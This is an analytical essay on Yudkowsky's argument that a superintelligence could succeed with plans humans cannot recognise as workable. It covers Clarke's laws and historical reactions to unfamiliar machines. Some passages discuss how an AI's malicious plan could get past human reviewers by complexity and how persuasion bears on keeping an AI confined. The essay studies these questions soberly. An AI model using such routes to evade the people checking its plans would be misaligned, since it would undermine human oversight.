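For most existing programs the difference runs the other way. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess engine might do on the board, but knows that it will not tip the board over, so the engine is uncontainable only in chess. Whether it is uncontainable also depends on the observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which describes engines of about ten years ago, advises an ordinary player to assume that an engine's odd moves are good, but does not extend this advice to a grandmaster with hours to think, who might have found a real mistake. "Strongly uncontainable" therefore means little without a specified observer and domain.

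An agent can also be unpredictable without being very capable. RandomBlue is the trivial case. A more interesting one, also in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip. After 5,000 generations of random changes and selection, the circuit could perfectly tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. Thompson then switched off the parts of the chip not connected to the main circuit, assuming they did nothing, and the circuit got worse. It had been using some subtle electromagnetic influence between unconnected parts, which a human designer would not have considered. It also depended on quirks of that chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

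This comes close to the air conditioner in the analogy, because an engineer who saw the wiring would have called some essential parts useless, as Thompson did. Unlike a medieval observer, though, the engineer already knew the relevant physical laws, those of electromagnetism, and lacked only detailed facts about one chip. More importantly for Yudkowsky's argument, the circuit came from an algorithm that was no more capable than a person. It had no theory of electromagnetism and simply kept whatever scored well. People can therefore encounter unrecognisable solutions long before anyone builds a superintelligence, and such a solution is poor evidence of a superior mind. However, the algorithm needed thousands of rounds of testing, so this method could not produce a plan that must succeed at the first attempt. The collection also doesn't show how often such solutions occur, because its organisers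 chose 32 of the most striking stories from 90 submissions.

An ordinary thief raises a similar difficulty. Suppose he learned the combination of a safe by watching its owner. Someone who didn't know the combination would give the plan "dial 38, 12, 71" almost no chance, yet it is certain to work, and knowing the combination would explain why. The requirement that *B* be general narrowly excludes this case. But a thief of no more than average intelligence would fully satisfy the definition if he knew that every safe from one factory opened with the same number. Strong uncontainability depends on who has which facts, and intelligence matters only if it helps an agent get them.

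Some plans are impossible for any mind to devise. AI Impacts, a research group, describes stories in which an AI in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, setting off a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. It objects that no intelligence could foresee such a chain, because a chaotic process somewhere along it would make the future unpredictable, though it adds that few people's views depend on stories like this. If the objection is right, the plan does not meet the condition that its real chance of success be high, and a reader who calls it hopeless is correct, however strange and clever it looks.

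The agent must also be able to find the plan. For example, every encrypted message has a key that decrypts it, and typing in that key would certainly work. But a good code gives no sign that one guess is closer than another, so a smarter agent may do no better than a stupid one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* excludes problems like this, where there is only one good solution and all the options around it are equally bad.

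### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky does not set out his argument in numbered steps, but the pieces fit together as follows.

1. A medieval observer who saw the complete design of an air conditioner would not have expected it to cool a room.
2. The cause was missing background facts, and a mind more capable than ours would acquire such facts before we do.
3. The domains that matter to us still hold background facts that we do not know.
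4. We could not make up for this by checking the mind's plans before it acted on them.

If all four are true, a superintelligence could succeed with a plan that people had read in full and did not expect to work. The stronger conclusion that people could not understand the plan even with an explanation needs a further premise.

5. We could not learn the missing facts, however well somebody taught us.

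The first premise is well supported if the observer has only the drawing and lives before the late eighteenth century. It matters less to the argument than its fame suggests, because it shows only that unrecognisable designs can exist. If historians found a tenth-century scholar who would have understood the outdoor coil, Thompson's circuit could serve as the example instead.

The second premise makes a sound claim about the past, but its claim about the future doesn't follow from that. Black and Evans knew things that the reader in Baghdad did not, though nobody has shown that they had better minds.

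Yudkowsky relies on the idea of a rich domain for the third premise. *Rich domain* defines this as a domain that is too large and irregular for us to search fully, and whose known rules do not let us easily rule out outcomes. The premise is false for noughts and crosses and plausible for the human brain. For subjects between these two, how far it holds depends on how much people already know about each one.

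Yudkowsky defends the fourth premise most directly in *AGI Ruin*, his list from 2022. He thinks people could not use an AI to protect the world by having it propose some decisive action and carrying it out only after checking the proposal. If people could not have made the plan themselves, the AI must know something they don't, at the very least that this sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.

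This assumes too quickly that people who could not invent a plan could not recognise it either. *B* has to exclude facts about which sequences of actions work, because people lack such a fact whenever a solution surprises them. The team with the six-legged robot did not know that any gait would keep all six feet off the ground, but they understood the answer as soon as they saw it. People could understand some of an AI's plans in the same way.

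He has a better argument in the same passage. To approve a plan safely, people have to know that it will do what they want and also that it will do nothing terrible, which is hard because a plan carried out in the real world has many consequences. He adds that nobody could guarantee this even about a human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them. This argument supports the fourth premise without appealing to unknown physics. It also makes the air conditioner less central, because a malicious plan could get past its readers by being long and complicated, even if every step relied on facts they knew.

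The conclusion is only that a superintelligence *could* win with a plan like this. It might not need to, if some perfectly understandable plan were good enough. The possibility still matters when estimating the most an AI could achieve. Arbital considers what would have happened if people in the tenth century had used their own understanding to set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth. Their limit would have been the best method they could see working, such as ice, wet linen or wind towers, so it would not have allowed for the air conditioner. The same approach applied to a superintelligence would tend to set the limit too low, by an unknown amount.

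The fifth premise would put people in the chimpanzee's position. The fourth does not follow from it, because people can test a machine they will never understand, as the medieval owners of a working air conditioner could. But if the fifth is false, the fourth is harder to defend, because people could in principle learn the missing facts before judging the plan. That would take time, and they would need some way of knowing that they were being taught honestly.

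In his definition, Yudkowsky lists the fifth premise among the open questions, asking whether a superintelligence will have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them at work. He sets aside one trivial sense in which people could always follow an explanation, by simulating with pencil and paper a mind that understands it. They would get the right answers without seeing why they were right, like the person who works through Deep Blue's program by hand. By 2022 he was leaning towards the pessimistic answer. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that an AI does not think in human concepts, and that the internal workings of the language model GPT-3 would very likely not translate well into thoughts people could understand. If so, teaching would be difficult, but the difference could still be a knowledge gap. The medieval example cannot settle the question, because everyone in it has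 a human brain.

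## Clarke's third law and the word "magic"

In 2022, Yudkowsky called the air conditioner "magic", a word many readers will associate with the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke's third law is "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Both men were thinking of people who meet a machine beyond their own science. But a machine can seem magical in several ways, and only one of them supports Yudkowsky's conclusion about superintelligence.

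### The three laws and earlier versions

Clarke at first published only one law, which appeared as "Clarke's Law" in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book that grew out of a series of essays for Playboy. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, but very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. In the same chapter he remarked that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. He did not present this as a law, but according to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the French translation called it his second law.

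The third law comes from a discussion of UFOs in the journal *Science*. A letter there had credited Clarke's first law to Isaac Asimov, and when Clarke wrote in to correct this in January 1968, he added that his third law was even more appropriate to the subject. Baker (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, reproduces Clarke's letter but cannot tell whether he meant it to introduce the law, because it refers readers to other works of his from that year. The law entered *Profiles of the Future* in a footnote to the 1973 revision. Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014) quotes the footnote, in which Clarke accepts the French label for the second law and says he will stop at three because three were enough for Newton.

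Other writers had said similar things before Clarke. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* cites Roger Bacon, who wrote in the thirteenth century that unlearned people take many secrets of art and nature for magic. MDWiki's *Clarke's three laws* adds a 1942 story by Leigh Brackett, which says that witchcraft to the ignorant is simple science to the learned, and a 1952 remark by Asimov that an uninformed public confuses scholars with magicians. All three writers contrast ignorant people with learned people of the same period, who could in principle have explained the apparent magic to them. Agatha Christie came closer to the medieval case in a 1933 story that describes the supernatural as only nature whose laws nobody yet understands.

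### Machines that Archimedes could have understood

*Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017) reprints most of Clarke's chapter, which is more useful here than the law itself. Clarke divides bad predictions into failures of nerve, where people have all the facts they need but refuse to accept what follows, and failures of imagination, where the vital facts are still undiscovered and people do not allow that such facts might exist.

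Clarke's example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by their light, proved him wrong within decades. The missing facts in such a failure correspond to *B* in the definition of strong uncontainability. The Pennsylvania legislators who thought Evans deranged were closer to a failure of nerve, since steam engines already existed.

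Clarke then divides modern machines into two "sharply defined classes". He imagines showing a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine and a helicopter to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. The materials and workmanship would astonish them, but he thinks all four would easily understand how the machines worked, apart from the electrical and control systems. None of them would understand a television, a computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar set, because however intelligent or well educated they were, they would have no mental framework for electron beams or atomic fission.

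The diesel engine is a doubtful choice for the first class. Its piston squeezes air until it is hot enough to light the fuel without a spark. The compressor in an air conditioner also relies on the fact that squeezing a gas heats it. Archimedes could have understood the pistons and shafts, but someone who used a fire piston would have had a better chance of explaining the ignition.

Clarke does not classify the air conditioner. It has the pumps and pipes of his first class, but Archimedes, Leonardo and Galileo would all have lacked the facts needed to see why it cools. Franklin is a borderline case because he cooled a thermometer far below freezing with evaporating ether in 1758 and lived until 1790, by which time chemists knew about latent heat. So Clarke's classes are less sharply defined than he says. He also imagines his thinkers examining actual machines, whereas the reader in Baghdad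 has only a drawing.

Clarke gives a better match for Yudkowsky's argument a few paragraphs later. He imagines telling a scientist of the nineteenth century or earlier about two pieces of uranium 235. Nothing happens while they are apart, but bringing them together suddenly releases as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist replies, "That's magic, not science." Around 1890 he could have given reasons. Energy has to come from a source such as a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring or a flywheel, and the plan involves none of these. The amount is also more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could supply.

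This example meets all three conditions of the definition, and in some ways it is more persuasive than the air conditioner. The plan takes two sentences to describe, so the scientist cannot have been confused by a complicated design. He also knows the best physics of his day and has a careful argument against the plan. Only the discovery of fission, which Clarke dates to 1939, would have shown him what was wrong with his argument.

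Clarke also listed expected and unexpected discoveries, sorting them by whether anyone had foreseen them. The unexpected ones include X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording and transistors. The expected ones include cars, submarines, spaceships, telephones, immortality, levitation and communication with the dead. This division is easy to confuse with the two classes of machine. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, confuses them in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, where he supposes that Clarke asked whether each invention would have perplexed a brilliant person from the past. But sound recording was unexpected even though Archimedes could have understood an early phonograph, in which a needle follows a groove cut by a voice. And people have imagined levitation for centuries without knowing how to do it.

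Kelly points out that Clarke cites no data for the list, and that the surprising inventions tend to depend on forces that people cannot see or compare with anything familiar. The air conditioner fits the second point well, since its refrigerant evaporates out of sight.

### A guided missile in 1920

John Campbell, the editor who rejected Vinge's story, had twice written about devices from the future. In 1941 he asked readers of his magazine, Astounding, what they would fetch from fifty years ahead with a time machine that worked only once. According to *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 21* (2011), his own answer was that any such gadget would be useless because nobody would have the industry to make another. He was wrong to think it practically certain that the object would run on atomic power, but his point about industry would have held for a computer chip from 1991.

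His 1948 editorial "No Copying Allowed", which the blog post *No Copying Allowed* (2014) reproduces at length, is more detailed. In it, an American guided missile of the late 1940s falls through time and lands, 90% intact, in a cornfield near an Army air base in about 1920. Witnesses have seen it fly at nearly a thousand miles an hour, and the country's best engineers and physicists take it apart.

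The engineers can work out what the wings and the automatic controls are for. But the only part that could be the engine is a tube open at both ends. It is a ramjet, which uses its own forward speed to compress the air it burns. It does not start below 250 miles an hour, and nothing in 1920 could carry it that fast. When the engineers fill the tanks and light the fuel, they start a fire that they have to put out. They conclude that the tube cannot be the engine.

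The investigators have little more success with the electronics. They understand the printed circuits but cannot reproduce them. They find small pieces of germanium that amplify a signal and copy them using the purest germanium their chemists can make, but the copies do not work because a transistor needs a particular impurity. A set of silver-plated rectangular pipes guides radar waves, but the investigators find the pipes empty, and they seem to do nothing. Some of the cobalt is radioactive, which the investigators believe is impossible. They eventually learn to make one component, a good small resistor of clay and graphite, and file the rest away.

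The gap is under thirty years, compared with about a thousand for the air conditioner, and Campbell's investigators have laboratories, scientific training and the object itself. If he is right, even a scientific civilisation can be baffled by technology a few decades ahead of its own. The fire in the tube also suggests that having a working machine is not always enough to learn what it does. A powered air conditioner blows cold air when switched on, but the ramjet works only under conditions that its finders cannot create and do not know it needs, so their reasonable test made the correct answer look less likely.

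But Campbell invented the story, and he made his investigators less well informed than they might have been. The physicist Lord Rayleigh had worked out how electrical waves could travel through hollow metal tubes in 1897, and the French engineer René Lorin had published the principle of the ramjet in 1913. Somebody who remembered the right article could have solved two of the puzzles. The radioactive cobalt is different, because nobody produced radioactivity artificially until 1934. The missile combines facts that nobody knew in 1920 with facts that some people knew but would not have thought to apply. Campbell was also mainly interested in whether people could copy the device, which is a separate question from whether they could tell what it did.

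### Three meanings of "magic"

In some of these stories, people think a device is supernatural. In others, they recognize it as technology but cannot explain it. Yudkowsky uses "magic" for a third situation, in which people can see the whole design and still cannot understand why it would work.

| Meaning of "magic" | Example | Could the observer judge the design beforehand? | What would a demonstration do? |
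|---|---|---|---|
| Supernatural | A medieval court that takes an engineer for a wizard | Often, if somebody showed it to them | Strengthen the belief in magic |
| Unexplained | Travellers in an alien ship | Unknown, since they have not seen the design | Teach them what it does |
| Opaque design | The reader in Baghdad; the scientist of 1890 | No | Show that it works, but not why |

Mark Twain's novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889) is about the supernatural kind of magic. Its hero, a nineteenth-century engineer, uses his technical knowledge to pass himself off as a wizard. We can reasonably infer that people who believe in wizards are easy to impress and manipulate, but not that they couldn't understand the tricks. Many of them would probably understand a simple one if somebody showed them how it worked.

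People can use a merely unexplained device well, though they may not be able to repair it or foresee its side effects. *The Ship Who Won* (1994), a novel that the University of Warwick describes, combines this kind of use with a belief in magic. The mages of a distant planet use ancient objects to throw lightning and levitate. A visiting spaceship's controlling mind correctly insists that they must be drawing power from somewhere. The source is an old alien weather-control machine, which is failing after centuries of misuse. The mages knew how to get what they wanted from it but didn't know what else they were doing.

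Only a design that remains opaque after study gives people reason to doubt that they can safely approve an AI's plans by reading them. Most people who cannot explain how a telephone works have never studied a diagram of one, so we cannot infer much from their ignorance about whether they could have judged the diagram. The reader in Baghdad has studied the drawing and reached the wrong conclusion, but may still be able to learn the missing facts or find out what the machine does by trying it.

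Clarke's third law therefore supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to. Clarke originally applied it to alien spacecraft that people might see in the sky, with no designs to examine, so it was about unexplained things. The uranium example, from the same book as the first law, supports Yudkowsky much better because it is about a design that the observer fully knows.

The words "sufficiently advanced" are also misleading, because they suggest that technology becomes more baffling as it advances. A popular corollary, which SF Encyclopedia credits to Barry Gehm, makes this explicit: any technology distinguishable from magic is insufficiently advanced. But a helicopter takes far more advanced engineering than a simple ether refrigerator, and Leonardo would have found the helicopter easier to understand. Whether a design is opaque depends on whether the observer knows the facts it uses.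 The physicist Chad Orzel complains in *Thoughts on Clarke's Laws* that the laws reveal more about the psychology of science-fiction writers and fans than about science. This is partly true of the third law, which is about observers rather than machines.

### "Intelligence is not magic"

People who doubt that a superintelligence could do anything very strange often say that intelligence is not magic. They mean that any mind, however clever, has to obey the laws of physics and cannot get what it wants just by thinking.

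*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 essay, accepts the point about physics but argues that ordinary people already do things that others would have thought impossible. Trevor Rainbolt has identified a country from a photograph of its pavement. Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York, with the right number of windows, after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Joaquín “El Chapo” Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by phone. The essay offers the last two examples as a warning to anyone who hopes to keep an AI confined.

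Readers of the essay raised good objections. Rainbolt's best-known clips are selected, and he credits long practice. Guzmán had money for bribes and a brother to run the business. Surrounded bank robbers usually do better by surrendering, so Voss was persuading them to act in their own interest. The feats seem to show specialised skill or useful connections more than general intelligence. None of them is magic in Yudkowsky's sense, because a person who hears about the bribes or the years of practice can see how the feat was possible. They do show that people are poor judges of what others can achieve, but this is a much weaker claim than the one about superintelligence.

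The example of Clarke's scientist of 1890 is a better reply. He appealed to the conservation of energy, which an atomic bomb does not violate. He was wrong because he did not know that energy could come from the atomic nucleus. The reader in Baghdad made a similar mistake, raising an objection that holds for a pipe full of water but not for one full of refrigerant. Anyone who says that physics rules out a plan assumes that they know everything the plan might use, and that assumption can be wrong even when the laws they cite are correct.

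People can also wrongly judge something impossible when they already have all the facts they need. *Quotes* (2025), a collection of long extracts from Clarke's book, includes his account of the astronomer Simon Newcomb. At the beginning of the twentieth century, Newcomb thought he had shown that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical flying machine. The Wright brothers flew at about the same time, using only known substances, machinery and forces. In 1926 a professor named Bickerton calculated that nitroglycerine holds only a tenth of the energy needed for its own weight to escape the Earth, and concluded that a rocket to the Moon was basically impossible. But a rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground, so that fuel does not have to escape.

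Clarke made a mistake of this kind himself. He wrote in 1999 that in 1962 he would have believed that a book-sized object could hold a whole library, but not that it could find any word instantly and display it in scores of typefaces.

These cases show that scientists are sometimes wrong to say that physics forbids something, but not how often. Clarke collected failures and did not count the scientists who correctly said that perpetual motion was impossible. Taken literally, his first law implies that they were probably wrong. Asimov noticed this problem and proposed in 1977 that when the public enthusiastically takes up an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists have denounced, the scientists are probably right. Physicists today also know far more about what the world contains than anyone did in 1890, so they have better grounds for ruling things out.

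### The black box objection

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thinks that appeals to a mind beyond our understanding have no content. In Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy*, he compares them with Intelligent Design, the theory that a designer made living things. He says the theory fails because it explains nothing, not because of its religious origins. To understand why an animal has some odd feature, we would need to know how the designer thinks, and the theory does not tell us. Hall thinks people who talk about superintelligence make the same mistake. They draw a line with cockroaches at one end and humans in the middle, and point to something at the far end, which he compares to the medieval Great Chain of Being that ran from beasts through men and angels to God.

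Clarke's list of expected inventions shows how serious the problem is. Somebody in the tenth century could have correctly predicted that people would one day cool their houses by a method nobody could yet imagine. But the same person could have predicted, with exactly the same justification, that people would one day talk to the dead by a method nobody could yet imagine. An appeal to unknown methods gives no help in choosing between the two predictions.

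However, a prediction can be definite about the result without specifying the method. Suppose a spectator doesn't know whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue, its random imitator, is playing. Seeing the next move doesn't help the spectator decide, because it is equally likely under either program. But if the spectator expects Deep Blue to win 99% of its games against some opponent and RandomBlue to win 1%, a single win multiplies the odds that Deep Blue is playing by 99, and a single loss divides them by 99. The spectator can therefore be wrong about the result even with no idea how either program will play.

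We have no record of superintelligences in conflict with humanity comparable to Deep Blue's record in chess, so a figure like the 99% would have to come from other evidence about a superintelligence's abilities and aims. The air-conditioner analogy cannot provide that evidence. It only rebuts the argument that a superintelligence could not do something because nobody can see how. Hall's objection is correct against anyone who treats our inability to understand a plan as a reason to expect it to succeed. It also applies to anyone who explains every failed prediction by saying the machine wasn't intelligent enough, since no result could then count against their view.

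In place of the black box, Hall proposes that progress comes from a variety of minds working together, because people think in different ways and each way makes some discoveries easier and others harder. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and primates, but evolution never produced a superintelligence. He takes this as a sign that several smaller brains are usually a better use of resources than one large one. He expects suitably organised human-level minds to do as well as any single superior mind at tasks beyond one person. Even if he is right, the problem of the unreadable drawing remains, because the vapour-compression cycle came from Cullen, Black, Evans and Perkins, none of whom was a superintelligence.

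## How people have responded to machines they could not explain

Mark Twain's courtiers, John Campbell's engineers and the tenth-century reader of Yudkowsky's blueprint are imaginary, but real people have also met machines they could not explain, and some of their reactions are on record. These reactions are a fair test of Clarke's third law. They are a less direct test of Yudkowsky's premise that a medieval observer would not have expected an air conditioner to work, because almost all of these people saw the machine running.

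### The emperor's lions

In 949 Berengar, the most powerful man in northern Italy, sent an envoy named Liudprand to the Byzantine emperor in Constantinople. Berengar wanted somebody who would travel at his own expense. According to the introduction to *The Works of Liudprand of Cremona*, Liudprand's stepfather paid for the journey because he wanted him to learn Greek.

The blog post *Byzantine automata* (2010) reprints Liudprand's description of his audience with the emperor. A gilded bronze tree stood in front of the throne, full of gilded birds that each sang the call of their own species. Lions of either bronze or gilded wood beat the ground with their tails and roared. Liudprand bowed to the floor three times. When he raised his head, the emperor, who had been sitting a little above the ground, was near the ceiling in different clothes.

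Liudprand admitted that he could not think how the emperor had been raised, but suggested that he might have gone up on something like the machine that lifts the timbers of a wine press. Gulizia (2016), reviewing a history of medieval automata (self-moving machines), finds this explanation feeble. It may well be wrong, but Liudprand was right to look for the cause among machines he knew from home rather than spirits or spells.

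Liudprand also wrote that he had felt neither fear nor astonishment. Gulizia thinks this was partly a pose, and that Liudprand knew about the throne from earlier audiences. Visitors had a reason to play down their surprise, which their hosts had a reason to exaggerate. An account of a Byzantine embassy to Baghdad in the same century says that a silver tree with whistling silver birds astonished the ambassador more than anything else he saw. *Robots at a Medieval Court*, on the Leiden Medievalists Blog, suggests this may be a slight overstatement, because Constantinople had had automata since at least the reign of Leo VI, who died in 912.

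Existing knowledge was enough to explain the throne. Hero of Alexandria had written about automata in the first century, including a mechanical theatre with thunder and fire. The emperor's engineers hid the machinery, but if they had shown it to Liudprand, he would probably have understood it. Clarke could have classed the throne with the helicopter as a machine that Archimedes would have understood.

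Western Europeans were still slow to build anything similar. According to a New Books Network summary of Truitt's *Medieval Robots* (2015), the history that Gulizia reviewed, automata first reached the Latin West as gifts from foreign courts, then became a subject for writers, and Western Europeans built elaborate ones only in the middle of the thirteenth century. That was about three hundred years after Liudprand's visit. The delay was presumably due to a shortage of skilled workshops, technical books and rich patrons rather than to any law of nature.

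### Where the sorcery stories came from

Latin writers attributed automata to the genius of craftsmen, unexplained cosmic forces or the power of demons, according to the publisher's description of Truitt's book. A writer could combine these explanations. In the French epic *Aymeri de Narbonne*, which Gulizia mentions, the caliph's court in Cairo has a tree with artificial birds, made by necromancy and driven by the wind. Truitt finds that writers often described the machines in the language of humble craft but presented their makers as very learned men. By the later twelfth century, writers counted the poet Virgil among these makers and credited him with a bronze fly that kept real flies away.

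Most of these objects are fictional. Gulizia warns that Truitt relies heavily on French literature, and that some of the lavish descriptions may reflect the art of description more than actual machines. They are good evidence of what an audience would enjoy hearing, but not of how people responded to an automaton in front of them.

The most famous sorcery story is about Gerbert of Aurillac, a monk from rural France who became Pope Sylvester II in 999 and died in 1003. Gulizia credits him with building a striking clock and two hydraulic organs at Reims. More than a century after his death, the English monk William of Malmesbury wrote that Gerbert had studied the stars and, at the right moment, cast a statue's head that could talk. *Gerbert and a Tenth-Century Robot?* (Beach Combing, 2018) quotes the passage, in which the head speaks only when spoken to and always truthfully answers yes or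 no to questions such as whether Gerbert would be pope. MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, also names William as the source of the legend that Gerbert learned sorcery in Muslim Spain and owned a book of spells stolen from an Arab philosopher.

No witness to any such head is known, so the story may not be a case of Clarke's law, with a clever machine mistaken for a magic head. Natural History (2022) dates the rumour of the head to as early as 999, but the tales of demons to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Ricklin (2015), in *Der Philosoph als Nekromant*, argues that William invented Gerbert the necromancer, and that the character expressed fears about the new knowledge then arriving from Arabic sources. If so, William was reacting to a kind of learning, and the machine was a product of the legend. According to MacTutor, the stories that circulated straight after Gerbert's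 death were about how much he knew.

### Roger Bacon on nature, craft and magic

Roger Bacon, the English friar whose remark about unlearned people anticipated Clarke's law, also explained how people mistake natural effects for magic, in a letter that the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates to about the 1270s. In the 1659 English translation, *Friar Bacon His Discovery of the Miracles of Art, Nature, and Magic*, he imagines that nobody knows a loadstone attracts iron. A swindler could draw figures and mutter charms over the stone, and bystanders would credit the charms. Bacon adds that some magicians fool themselves in the same way, abandoning the natural operation that produced the effect and carrying on with the charms because they think the charms worked.

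Bacon gives ordinary explanations for other wonders. Voices that seem to come from spirits may come from a ventriloquist, or from somebody speaking through hollow canes hidden in the grass. A charm hung around a patient's neck can help because it gives the patient hope.

He then lists machines that he says people can build by craft alone, including ships that move faster with one man steering than with a full crew rowing, cars that move without animals, and devices for walking on the seabed. *In the Cloud*, a modern translation of this part of the letter, has him promise that there is "no magic whatsoever" in them. He does not explain how any of them works.

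Roger Bacon was willing to believe in a machine he did not understand, as long as he took its cause to be natural. This protected him from the swindler with the loadstone but not from false reports. He also accepted that a wolf can make a man hoarse by seeing him first, and that a leper infects people more easily if he wants to. He proposed a remedy in his *Opus Maius*. *Roger Bacon on Experimental Science* describes it as a science of experience that can test what nature, craft and trickery can each do, and what magicians only dream of. He complained that ordinary students knew nothing about it.

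One item on Bacon's list is closer to Yudkowsky's example than anything at Constantinople. It is a flying machine in which a seated man turns a crank to make artificial wings beat. Bacon had never seen one and knew nobody who had, but he knew a wise man who had worked out the design, and he declared it possible, apparently because of the man's reputation. A man turning a crank could not have lifted any machine that anyone could build in the thirteenth century. Bacon made the opposite mistake to Yudkowsky's medieval reader, who rejects a design that would work.

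### Portuguese guns in Japan

In the 1540s a ship carrying Portuguese traders reached Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. The main Japanese source is the *Teppoki*, or "Account of Firearms", which the Zen monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote in 1606 for the son of the island's former lord. *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai, 2002) translates the important passages.

Two of the traders carried a heavy, straight object two or three feet long. It had a passage inside, closed at one end, and a small hole in the side for fire. Bunshi writes that its shape was like nothing else. One trader put in powder and a lead pellet, closed one eye, and hit a small white target. The flash was like lightning and the noise like thunder. The lord, Tokitaka, bought two of the guns at a very high price and practised until he never missed. He also had a retainer learn to mix the powder.

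Tokitaka then told his blacksmiths to make more. After months of work they had made something very similar in shape, but they did not know how to close one end of the barrel. The next year a blacksmith arrived on another foreign ship and taught one of Tokitaka's men how to do it. Within about another year the islanders had made several dozen guns.

Bunshi does not explain why closing the barrel was difficult. The Nippon Foundation says that a threaded bolt sealed the breech, the rear end of the barrel, and that nobody in Japan then knew how to make screws. This is plausible, because the plug has to withstand the explosion and is more useful if it can be removed for cleaning, but cutting a matching thread inside an iron tube is hard. However, the passages Murai translates do not mention a screw, so it is an interpretation of Bunshi's phrase.

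The Japanese smiths lacked a technique that one visitor could teach them. Neither they nor the Portuguese knew why gunpowder explodes, since chemists did not work out how burning happens until the late eighteenth century. A gunsmith needed only a recipe for the powder and a sound barrel. MLIT, a Japanese government ministry, says that within a decade guns were being made in several parts of the country, in workshops often founded by swordsmiths. By then the Japanese makers had begun to make their own improvements.

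Historians disagree about how far to trust the *Teppoki*. Conlan (2003) points out that Bunshi wrote it sixty-three years after the event and that it glorifies the Tanegashima family. He also argues that guns were less new than Bunshi implies. In 1466 an official from the Ryukyu kingdom, on the islands to the south, startled bystanders in Kyoto by firing a gun, and archaeologists have found bullets at a Ryukyuan fort destroyed in 1458. If some of Tokitaka's people had heard of such weapons, the gap in their understanding was smaller than it seems.

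Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, defends Bunshi. Bunshi dates the ship's arrival to the twenty-fifth day of the eighth month and names that day's position in the sixty-day calendar cycle. The two matched only in 1543 in the sixteenth century, so Tsumura concludes that Bunshi was working from a record made at the time. Murai prefers 1542, partly because one of the lord's retainers took a gun to China in 1544, which leaves too little time for the islanders to have made it if the first ship came in 1543. The calendar argument is the better evidence for the date of arrival, but it does not show that the record also described the trouble with the breech. That part of Bunshi's account could have come from family memory. With either date, about a year passed between the arrival of the first guns and the lesson in how to close the breech.

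### Spanish weapons in Mexico

Yudkowsky imagines an Aztec on the shore who has to guess from the size of a ship what else its builders might have. The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Nahuas, the people of central Mexico who included the Aztecs, quickly understood that the Spaniards had better technology and did not treat it as the work of gods.

After the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma had the coast watched. When Hernando Cortés landed in 1519, court painters recorded how many men, boats and "deer", meaning horses, he had brought. A Franciscan who arrived a few years later heard that the first villagers to see cavalry thought a horse and its rider were a single creature, but realised their mistake within days.

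The warriors who fought the Spaniards in 1520 and 1521 studied Spanish weapons closely. They used captured lances and got captured crossbowmen to shoot for them or teach them to shoot, though the bolts went astray. When they took a cannon, they realised they had neither the skill nor the ammunition to fire it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from getting it back. They made extra-long spears against horsemen, and their canoemen learned to zigzag so fast that gunners could not aim at them.

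The Mexica could also find Spanish machinery ridiculous. Cortés's carpenters built a catapult to attack Tenochtitlan, and he thought the sight of it terrified the defenders. In the Nahua account, the stone went up and came almost straight down, and the Spaniards stood around jabbing their fingers in each other's faces.

The opposing view is old and still has defenders. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, wrote in 1552 that the Indians had called the strangers gods. Nahua texts from the 1550s contain the same claim, and in one of them Moctezuma is so distressed that he wants to run away and hide. Miguel León-Portilla brought these texts to a wide readership in *The Broken Spears*, and Hugh Thomas relied on similar accounts in his history of the conquest. Tzvetan Todorov went furthest, arguing in *The Conquest of America* that the Aztecs could not improvise when they needed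 to and were paralysed by a belief that the Spaniards were gods.

Townsend first points out that no surviving Nahua account dates from the 1520s or 1530s. The most important, Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, comes from interviews with old men decades after the war. They had probably fought in it as young warriors, but they would not have sat in Moctezuma's council. She thinks their account of his despair is a later attempt to explain the defeat. The Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a dangerous spirit or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Cortés once sent a scarred, lame, one-eyed old musketeer to accompany some allies as their *teotl*, which makes little sense if the word meant only a glorious god.

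Townsend is convincing about the fighting, because people who sink a useless cannon are treating it as a weapon. The evidence about 1519 is thinner, and historians still disagree about it. Moctezuma may have been unsure what the strangers were while he had only reports of them. The word *teotl* also applied to the men. Even if many Nahuas thought at first that the visitors were more than human, it wouldn't follow that they found crossbows and iron mysterious. The Nahua word for metal, *tepoztli*, appears more often than any other in Book Twelve, and the earliest Nahua history of the war simply records that Nahua leaders were dying from guns and iron bolts.

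The Aztecs never made guns during the war, whereas the smiths of Tanegashima were making them within about two years. The smiths already worked iron, had peace to experiment in, and had visitors willing to sell them guns and teach them, while the Aztecs had no iron industry and were under attack. We can therefore infer very little from this difference about which people understood a gun better when they first saw one.

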